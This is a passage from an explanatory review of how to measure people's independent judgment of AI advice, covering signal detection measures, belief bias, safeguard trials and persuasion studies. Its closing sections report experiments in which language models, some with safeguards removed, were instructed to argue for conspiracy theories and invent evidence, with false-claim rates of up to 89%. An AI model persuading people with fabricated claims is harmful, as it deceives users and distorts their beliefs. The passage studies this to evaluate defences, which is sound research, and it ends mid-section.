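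Defenders of inoculation responded by applying the same method to more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious or more credulous overall. The team includes Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the original study of 13,564 players.

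Stafford praises the analysis, which was preregistered and has open data, but worries that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, adding more of them won't correct it. For example, the false headlines might have signs of falsehood that are obvious once somebody points them out but rare in real misinformation. Training could then improve people's scores a lot while barely helping them with the misinformation they encounter in daily life.

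*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines the individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge news false, whether or not it was, but no better at telling true news from false. Paying people for correct answers made them better at telling the two apart and did not change how readily they judged news false. Perhaps people can often tell true news from false better than they do, but don't make the effort. If so, a safeguard may help more by getting users to try than by teaching them about tricks.

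So it remains unclear whether inoculation improves discernment. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) is a preregistered plan to compute d' and c for experiments found through a systematic literature search, rather than only those from one research group, which might help answer the question. Both sides now agree on what to measure. A company that reports only how many bad answers its warning stopped repeats the mistake that started the dispute, because that count doesn't show whether users also rejected more good answers.

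### Arguments with believable conclusions

People tend to accept an invalid argument as valid if they already believe its conclusion, as with the earlier argument about flying bats. Psychologists call this belief bias.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, describe a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues that used arguments about cigarettes. Take the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes aren't addictive, which is hard to believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things aren't cigarettes, although everybody knows that to be true. These were the shares of participants who accepted arguments of each type:

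| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

Twice as many people accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions as accepted the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Acceptance was 38 percentage points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but no different when they were believable. For three decades, most psychologists took such results to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. Some proposed that people accept conclusions they like without much thought but look for flaws in arguments for conclusions they dislike.

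Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that this was largely an artifact of subtracting percentages. They had people rate their confidence from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid" and drew ROC curves from the ratings. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve. Believable conclusions had lowered people's threshold for calling an argument valid without affecting their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. Showing this took confidence ratings, because the yes-or-no answers from the cigarette experiment still give a d' of 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones. When people accept 92% of believable conclusions, valid or not, their yes-or-no answers reveal little about finer distinctions they might be able to make.

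Klauer and Kellen disputed the reanalysis, and Dube and colleagues replied. One concern was that the reanalysis had pooled people and arguments that differed, which can distort the curve. Trippas and colleagues, including both Kellen and Dube, later analyzed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allows for such differences. Believability had no general effect on discrimination, but the effect varied with reasoning ability, so belief may still change how well some people reason.

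People who read moral arguments nearly always have a view on the conclusion, so a test of a safeguard should include arguments for conclusions each user likes and for ones they dislike. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) similarly separate people's sensitivity to truth when judging news from their general threshold for accepting claims and from "myside bias", the tendency to accept whatever fits one's own views.

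Ignoring myside bias can also distort d'. Suppose a vegetarian accepts 93% of sound and 69% of unsound arguments against eating meat, but only 31% of sound and 7% of unsound arguments in favor of it. Her d' is 0.98 for each side. If researchers pool the two sets, she accepts 62% of the sound and 38% of the unsound arguments, and her d' falls to 0.61. The pooled figure understates her ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones because she applies a looser standard to arguments for her own side. A safeguard that removed this double standard would help her, but it would not improve that ability.

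### How well people judge AI advice

Following correct AI advice is a hit, and following incorrect advice is a false alarm. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the formulas for d' and c to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. They looked at cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's, because only then does the person have to choose between them.

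People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of these cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. On these tasks, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were also reluctant to take advice, unlike the common picture of users who believe everything a machine tells them.

Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The tiebreaking procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to advised people's poor discrimination between right and wrong advice and their reluctance to follow it. Their averages suggest that reluctance mattered more. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in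 71% of cases when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d' of about 0.48, only slightly higher than the advised people's 0.43. But they agreed with the AI far more often, which improved accuracy because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

One reason not to use accuracy as a measure of independent judgment is that people can become more accurate just by following the AI more often. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, while people on their own were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that simply taking more advice would have made people at least as accurate as the tiebreaking procedure. It would not have made them any better at recognizing the AI's mistakes.

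Explanations did not clearly help people recognize those mistakes. Across 16 versions of the tasks in which the AI's answer came with an explanation, the researchers found no clear overall pattern in either d' or c. Most of these explanations only highlighted words or showed similar examples, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that argues for its answer. In four of the ten main datasets, the researchers also had to infer how often people took advice by comparing separate groups, which is less reliable than watching the same people change their answers.

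### A trial of three safeguards

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested safeguards on advice that did come with reasons. They gave 400 Americans two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and two photographs of jars whose chickpeas or jellybeans they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice for each question. They randomly assigned each participant to see it in one of four forms:

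- unchanged, with an answer and an explanation;
- with a disclaimer that asked the user to verify the information;
- with words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been uncertain;
- with the answer only implied, so that the user had to work it out from the explanation.

The table shows the results for LSAT questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The d' values are calculated from the published rates.

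| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three safeguards (the disclaimer, highlighting and implied answers) reduced overreliance. With highlighting and implied answers, people also followed less of the good advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved what Bo and colleagues call appropriate reliance, which they measure as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

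That ratio has the same weakness as the simple difference. For the invented stern warning, it would rise from 1.33 to 1.62, although d' doesn't change. In a real example, the jar task, people who saw the unchanged advice followed 91% of the good advice and 85% of the bad, if any move towards the advice counts as following it. With the final number left out, people followed 67% and 57%. Overreliance fell by 28 points and the ratio rose slightly, from 1.07 to 1.18, but d' fell from 0.30 to 0.26. If only a move of more than halfway counts, d' fell from 0.56 to zero. Leaving out the number seems to have made people ignore the advice more, whether it was good or bad.

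The disclaimer's success in the LSAT task also deserves some doubt. The ratio was higher with the disclaimer (p = 0.04), but a disclaimer with no effect would produce such a result about 4% of the time. Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result at that level isn't surprising. The LSAT result also depends on only two questions, and the disclaimer had no clear effect on the ratio in the jar task.

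*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), places this trial among 17 other studies and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues it covers. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study, it helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately across three kinds of task. This makes sense in terms of signal detection, because a specific warning helps users tell good answers from bad ones. A general warning doesn't show which answers are bad, so unless it prompts users to check, they can mostly only raise their threshold for accepting any answer.

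Only one of the 18 studies in the review's table reports sensitivity and response bias as its outcomes. It tested how a chatbot's politeness affects people taking a hard quiz. The raw data from many of the other studies should be enough to calculate both measures, as long as participants saw good and bad answers.

### What the method assumes

The formulas for d' and c assume that users' impressions of sound and unsound arguments are both normally distributed, with equal spread. If impressions of sound arguments vary more, d' comes out too high for strict users and too low for lenient ones. A warning that only makes people stricter could then appear to improve their discernment. Trippas and colleagues found no systematic sign of this problem in judgments of short logical arguments, but that result may not hold for a page of moral philosophy. Researchers can check the assumptions by collecting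 confidence ratings.

Errors in the answer key also distort the result. Suppose 10% of the arguments labeled sound are actually unsound, and vice versa. Users who accept 80% of sound and 40% of unsound arguments will appear to accept 76% and 44%, and their d' will drop from 1.10 to 0.86. The errors affect every group in the experiment, so they mainly make a real improvement harder to detect.

Pooling different people's answers causes the same problem as pooling the vegetarian's two sets of arguments. If half the users are lenient and half are strict, the pooled d' is lower than a typical user's. A safeguard that made their thresholds more alike would then raise the pooled d' without making anyone a better judge. The d' values for the trial of three safeguards come from pooled answers, because each participant answered too few questions to calculate an individual d'.

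### How many arguments each person must judge

Measuring one person's discernment takes many arguments. Someone who accepts all five sound arguments in a test has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a hit and one extra argument to the count, which lowers the rate to 92%. The resulting d' then depends as much on the length of the test as on the person's discernment.

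Even without such extremes, chance has a large effect on the measured d'. For a user whose true rates are 80% and 40%, the standard error of d' is about 0.6 with ten arguments of each kind. Her true value is 1.10, but her measured value could easily be 0.5 or 1.7. With 100 arguments of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.2. Existing tests are often much shorter than that. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test of belief bias with eight logical arguments.

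Comparing groups is much easier, because individual errors tend to average out. Suppose people's true d' values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person judges ten sound and ten unsound arguments. About 100 people per group would be plenty to detect an improvement as large as the one from 0.59 to 1.10. Detecting an improvement of 0.2 with 80% probability would take about 250 per group.

Researchers should also avoid calculating a separate d' for each person from so few answers. The plan in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* instead uses a mixed probit model, which estimates the effects on d' and c from all the answers at once. The model lets each person's threshold and level of discernment vary around a group average, so a participant who accepts everything doesn't produce an infinite score.

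More participants cannot make up for too few different arguments. The 13,564 players of *Bad News* all rated the same two true items, so their results provide very little evidence about true news in general. Each person cannot read very many arguments as long as Nadia's, since twenty could take most of an hour. The practical solution is to write perhaps a hundred or more and give each person a random selection, with equal numbers of good and bad ones. The analysis can then allow for differences between arguments as well as between people.

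## Do good arguments change minds more than bad ones?

People often come away from an argument a little more or less sure, without clearly accepting or rejecting it, so many experiments measure belief change, such as the 40-point rise in Nadia's rating. That rise would be worrying if a terrible argument could have moved her just as far, but not if it would have left her at 30.

### Belief change and argument quality

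A better measure is how steeply belief change rises with the quality of the argument. Suppose experts rate three arguments for the same claim at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers randomly assign users of two chatbot interfaces to read one argument each, with these invented results:

| | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.8 | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface A | 10 points | 12 points | 14 points | 12 points |
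| Interface B | 0 points | 12 points | 24 points | 12 points |

The average change is the same for both interfaces, but an extra 0.1 of argument quality adds 4 points with interface B and less than 1 point with interface A. A slope of zero means that quality makes no difference. This happens both when users believe everything and when they ignore everything, so the average is needed to tell the two apart. The average also helps to detect a safeguard that makes everyone move half as far, which halves the slope even though users still weigh the arguments in the same proportions.

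The design comes from psychologists such as Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who around 1980 gave people either strong or weak arguments for the same proposal. They wanted to know when people think about the content of a message and when they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) used a similar design with 232 professionals, who read invented emails in which one employee advised another. Strong emails cited evidence such as statistics, and weak ones offered personal opinions. Participants estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, before and after reading it. Strong arguments raised these estimates by 18.7 points more than weak ones did. The words "Edited by ChatGPT" lowered the estimates by about 7 points but had no detectable effect on the gap between strong and weak arguments. However, participants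 were predicting someone else's decision rather than revising their own views.

Many of these experiments are partly circular because they judge an argument's strength by how convincing people find it. Karabelnicoff and Madsen checked their arguments by asking 70 other people to rate them, so a steep slope partly shows that two groups agree about what sounds convincing. A fallacy that fooled everybody would count as a strong argument, so tests of independent judgment need expert ratings or planted flaws instead.

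The strength of an argument has made much less difference when the argument is a moral one. In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported that a strong argument persuaded people more than a weak one if they had time to reflect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications with 347 and 717 Czech students, who read an argument that sex between consenting adult siblings is morally acceptable. The argument's strength had no detectable effect in the smaller study and a very small one in the larger. Two minutes of reflection didn't change this in either study.

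### How far should a belief move?

For factual claims, probability theory provides a benchmark. Bayes' rule can be written as:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds describe a belief before and after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 25% chance that crabs feel pain, or odds of 1 to 3. The chatbot tells her about an experiment in which crabs left a good shelter to escape electric shocks. If this result is four times as likely if crabs feel pain, her odds should become 4 to 3, or about 57%. If she jumps to 90%, she is treating the result as 27 times as likely if crabs feel pain. If she moves only to 30%, she is treating it as less than 1.3 times as likely.

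The same evidence should move people by different numbers of percentage points depending on where they start. A likelihood ratio of 4 takes someone from 25% to 57%, but someone at 90% only to 97%. Comparing changes in points can therefore make confident people look stubborn when they have responded to the evidence correctly.

Assigning a likelihood ratio to a philosophical argument is much harder. Crabs might well behave differently if they felt no pain, but the argument that taste doesn't justify causing pain would exist, word for word, whether or not eating meat is wrong. Many philosophers also think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it isn't clear how to compare a world where the claim is true with one where it is false. Bayes' rule also describes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs. She would learn nothing from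 a valid argument whose premises she already accepted, but real people learn a lot from such arguments.

A capable chatbot can find a respectable argument for almost any position, so the mere fact that it found one for this position should hardly change Nadia's mind.

Consistency checks still work for philosophical arguments. Suppose Nadia gives an 80% probability to each of the two premises of a valid argument. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 40%, so she should give the conclusion at least 60%. If she gives it 40%, her probabilities are inconsistent. Either raising the conclusion's probability or lowering a premise's can be a reasonable fix. Researchers can therefore reasonably expect better moral arguments to move people more, but they can't say by exactly how many points.

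### Good reasons, absurd reasons and no reasons

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain on moral advice from AI. They used everyday dilemmas in which self-interest conflicts with consideration for others. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

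In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author had no detectable effect on their answers, although participants rated the philosopher more reliable than the AI (58 versus 51 out of 100). Participants answered only after reading the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how far either kind of advice moved them.

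The second experiment, with 490 people, added a rating beforehand and tested whether the AI's track record mattered. Participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their choice. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give half of them useless advice. For example, when someone asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38.

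Everyone then saw sensible advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma about a used car. On average, people's answers changed by 18.5 points. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart if AdviceAI had been helpful and about 29 if it had been useless. That difference could easily be chance, but the bad record is unlikely to have reduced the AI's influence by more than about 5 points.

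This result fits two very different explanations. Participants may have judged the reasons on their merits, as one can with good reasons from an unreliable source. Or they may have deferred to any advice that sounded competent. In the third experiment, Landes and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by varying the reasons. AdviceAI was helpful to all 663 participants at first, and then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways:

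- with good reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand;
- with no reasons, only a recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma to make the text equally long;
- with absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

| Advice | Average movement towards the selfish option |
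| --- | --- |
| Good reasons | about 10 points |
| No reasons | 6.9 points |
| Absurd reasons | −6.9 points |

The figure for good reasons is calculated from the published averages. Good reasons did not differ significantly from no reasons, while absurd reasons did significantly worse than none and seem to have pushed people in the opposite direction from the advice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire in their preregistration and advise caution about it. No group answered twice without advice, so nobody knows how far answers would have drifted without it.

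Belief change was about 14 points higher with no reasons than with absurd ones, but only about 3 points higher with good reasons than with none. The researchers conclude that people follow moral advice if it "seems good enough", meaning that they check it for obvious nonsense and otherwise defer. Without the no-reason condition, the researchers would have seen only a 17-point gap between good and absurd reasons, and might have concluded that people weigh reasons carefully. They did not test subtly flawed reasons, such as the shift in the meaning of "right" in the yacht argument, but someone who checks only for nonsense would probably miss such a flaw.

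### Did the participants really defer?

Good reasons may still have had an advantage over no reasons, even though the difference was not significant. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points for that advantage, so the good reasons could have added nothing or roughly doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

The good reasons may also have been weak. They came from the selfish advice in the first experiment, where participants rated such advice 39 out of 100 for quality on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Telling someone that $100 could go towards "future tech upgrades" gives them little new information. Participants in the third experiment did agree more strongly that AdviceAI had given good reasons when it gave these reasons than when it gave none, but they could have thought so without learning anything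 relevant to the decision.

The most serious rival explanation is that participants supplied the missing reasons themselves. The reason to prefer $300 to $200 is obvious, and the version without reasons repeated both prices. The recommendation may have led people to consider the dilemma from the seller's side and agree. On Howell's definition, this would not be deference if their belief then rested on that reason alone. This explanation would also account for why absurd reasons did worse, since mentioning sentient laptops distracts from the obvious reason and makes the selfish option look silly.

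Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found a similar pattern with a much harder dilemma. They asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, either with an argument or without one. The table shows how many then said that pushing him was right:

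| Source of advice | Advice in favor | Advice against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, and the arguments added nothing detectable to it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice as an escape from a painful choice. That explanation seems less likely for the laptop choice, which isn't very painful. But participants could have supplied the reasons themselves here too, because "five lives are more than one" and "don't kill an innocent man" are easy to think of.

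Researchers could test this by asking participants to list considerations on both sides before they see any advice. If people who already listed a reason for the recommended option follow bare advice more often, they are probably supplying reasons themselves. Researchers could also use dilemmas where the decisive reason is unfamiliar, so that a bare recommendation can't bring it to mind. They could give some participants the neutral description without the recommendation, or test whether people apply the reason to a new case. Until someone runs such tests, the experiments show only that stated reasons added little to these recommendations, not that people deferred.

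### The case that evidence persuades

Stafford is much more optimistic in *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025). He argues that AI persuades people the way humans do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that this is good news for human rationality.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later provided some of the best support for his view. Earlier work had found that conversations with an AI substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories. To find out why, they ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans and removed possible causes one at a time. The effect survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. It weakened substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.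 The AI still told those participants that their theory was false, so they could have deferred to it, but their beliefs changed much less.

This seems to contradict the findings on moral advice. A plausible explanation is that the participants differed in how much they already knew. Few believers in a conspiracy theory know the evidence against it in detail, so the AI can tell them something new, while everybody can already see why $300 is better than $200. If this is right, reasons matter most when people could not have thought of them alone. Philosophical arguments probably fall in between, because they sometimes contain a distinction or a counterexample that a reader would not have found.

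Costello and colleagues compared arguing with facts to arguing without them, rather than good arguments to bad ones. Their AI also had most of the evidence on its side, because it was arguing against conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes what happens when an AI argues for them instead.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how AI persuades and one of Stafford's main sources. The researchers had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values or present plenty of facts and evidence. They measured persuasion by comparing people's final opinions with those of a control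 group.

The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the message to each user added less than half a point on average.

But many of the claims were false. The researchers had a model with web search check 466,769 of them, after confirming that its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. In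 the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

People may still care whether the facts are true. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Given the accuracy rates, that is roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims, against at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones. Even a user who ignored every false claim would have heard about twice as many accurate ones, and might reasonably have changed their views more.

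Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy is a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a cause of the persuasion. When they told one model to make information up, its persuasiveness did not significantly change. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuade more than accurate ones. Neither result answers the more important question for independent judgment, which is whether inaccurate claims persuade less, as they should if people can spot them.

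Stafford compares the models' behavior to the philosophical definition of bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true. He expects people to stop trusting models that sacrifice accuracy. But these results don't establish that evidence persuaded the participants. The study counted checkable claims, and participants had about nine minutes per conversation, hardly enough to check two dozen. Some may have taken the number of facts as a sign of expertise, which is closer to deference than to weighing evidence. A true fact can also mislead if the AI omits everything on the other side, and these models were arguing for positions the researchers had assigned.

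### Detail and tone

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, separately varied the detail and tone of AI responses. Their 304 American participants rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading a short AI response to each. The less detailed responses contained one key fact and one citation, while the more detailed ones contained at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was either hedged, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", neutral, or confident, with phrases such as "undoubtedly".

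Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief switch, where someone crosses the midpoint of the scale, from a belief shift, which is how far someone moves towards the AI's position. Nadia's move from 30 to 70 was both a switch and a shift of 40. If the chatbot had defended eating meat and she had moved from 30 to 20, that would have been a shift of 10 without a switch, and a study that counted only switches would have missed it.

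More detailed responses shifted beliefs about 3.7 points further and made people more likely to switch sides. Compared with hedging, a neutral tone shifted beliefs 5.8 points further and a very confident tone 3.4 points further, but only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to switch sides. Overconfidence may have put some people off, though Wu and colleagues report no direct test of the neutral tone against the confident one.

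The tone added no evidence about the claims, because the researchers had a language model rewrite the same content. But responding to tone can still be rational. If an adviser usually hedges when it is likely to be wrong, "I'm not sure" is a good reason to give its advice less weight, and participants couldn't know that the hedges in this experiment were unrelated to accuracy. Citations can likewise be a reason to give advice more weight if they are real and relevant. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so the study can't show whether detail and tone make people worse at rejecting wrong answers.

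### Testing a safeguard

These results suggest how to test whether a safeguard makes people's beliefs depend more on the quality of the reasons they are given. Researchers could give people a sound argument (or, on disputed moral questions, a valid one), a version with one subtle flaw, or a bare recommendation, all at the same length and in the same tone. The two arguments should contain the same number of factual claims. Otherwise, a stronger link between argument quality and belief change might only mean that users of the safeguard had become more easily swayed by the number of facts or by confident prose.

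Such a test needs many participants because it compares two differences. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 22 points. With that much variation, a study that shows each person one argument would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that widens the gap between the effects of sound and flawed arguments by 10 points, and about 2,400 to detect a 5-point widening. Both figures cover only the two arguments, so including the bare recommendation would require more people.

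## How well do people resist an AI told to mislead them?

Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Tom accepts every answer, so he is right 95 times. Nadia catches half of the chatbot's mistakes and rejects 2% of its correct answers, so she is right about 96 times. Their scores are almost the same, even though only Nadia is using her own judgment. If the chatbot were wrong on half of the questions, Tom would be right 50 times and Nadia 74.

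A stress test has the AI argue for something false, or argue badly, in some trials, because the mistakes it makes by itself may be rare, and many will come on hard questions where users would struggle anyway.

### The steps of a stress test

The participant first rates a claim, and a random draw then decides whether the AI argues for or against it. If the AI always opposed the participant's view, the people it misled would all have started out right, and they might differ from those who started out wrong in education or trust in AI. It also helps if participants start near the middle of the scale, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95.

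After the conversation, the participant rates the claim again, and the researchers check whether the AI followed its instructions. Some models refuse to argue for falsehoods, or start to and then drift towards the truth, so belief in the falsehood may drop for reasons unrelated to the participant's judgment. To check for this, researchers can have a second model read each conversation and record whether the first one tried to persuade in the assigned direction.

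Discarding only the failed conversations skews the comparison if the AI refuses mainly when a claim is absurd, because the remaining misleading conversations will be about more plausible claims than the truthful ones. A fairer comparison also leaves out truthful conversations about claims that the AI would have refused to defend. Finally, the researchers debrief participants by telling them how the AI misled them and correcting what it said.

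### Scoring the truth advantage

The truth advantage is the extent to which the same persuader moves people more when arguing for a truth than for a falsehood:

truth advantage = movement towards the AI's side when it is right − movement towards its side when it is wrong

As with the slope for argument quality, researchers need the average movement to distinguish users who believe everything from users who ignore everything. Drift can also distort the score. If all the claims are false and everyone's ratings would have risen by 1 point anyway, the AI seems 1 point better at misleading and 1 point worse at informing, so the truth advantage comes out 2 points too low. A control group that talks to the AI about something unrelated can reveal this drift.

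The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers on a two-choice quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them. Participants chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it argued for the right one and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a truth advantage of 43 points. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Compared with them, accuracy rose by 12.2 points when Claude was truthful and fell by 15.1 when it was deceptive, which gives a truth advantage of about −3 points.

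That figure isn't quite fair either, because accuracy had only 30 points of room to rise and 70 to fall. Truthful persuasion produced 41% of the possible rise and deceptive persuasion 22% of the possible fall, a 19-point advantage for truth. Starting people near the middle of the scale avoids most of this ambiguity. Starting confidence may matter for other reasons too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a truth advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answers.

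### Four experiments on conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four stress tests with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. A random draw decided whether the AI argued for or against the theory. An AI with web search later rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone. The tests had no control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no drift in control groups.

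The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and gave it permission to invent evidence. The typical conversation lasted about five minutes. Belief started at 55 on average, rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The truth advantage was therefore −1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 1. About 27% of the misleading AI's checkable claims were false, compared with 12% of the truthful one's, but the higher rate of false claims did not noticeably reduce its influence.

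Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and more informative, and found it no more biased. One reason may be that they had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them more. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same paper, however, the AI that argued against the theories received better ratings. Still, the first experiment suggests that asking users to rate an AI's arguments is a poor way to find out whether they can tell that it is misleading them.

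The second experiment used standard GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. In the third, it was told to use only true claims. The fourth tested four newer models that again had permission to invent evidence. The table shows how many points belief moved in each case, except for one model that mostly did not follow its instructions.

| AI | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against | Truth advantage | False claims when arguing for |
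| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, true claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 82% |

When the AI was free to lie, the truth advantage was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The exception was GPT-5.2, which really tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Its users would have seemed almost impossible to mislead if no one had checked what the AI did.

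Some people were much easier to move than others. Those who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views made no reliable difference.

### What the instruction to tell the truth did

Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut its misleading effect by about two thirds and hardly changed its effect when it argued against a theory. The misleading effect fell partly because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did comply, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the 7-point drop from the standard model, and the failures to comply for about 3.

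The instruction protected people's beliefs, but there is no sign that it improved their judgment, because the AI they faced was less persuasive. A company could reasonably prefer this kind of protection, since users don't have to do anything. But a test of whether displaying both sides helps users judge should give the AI the same instructions with and without the display.

### The findings that favor truth

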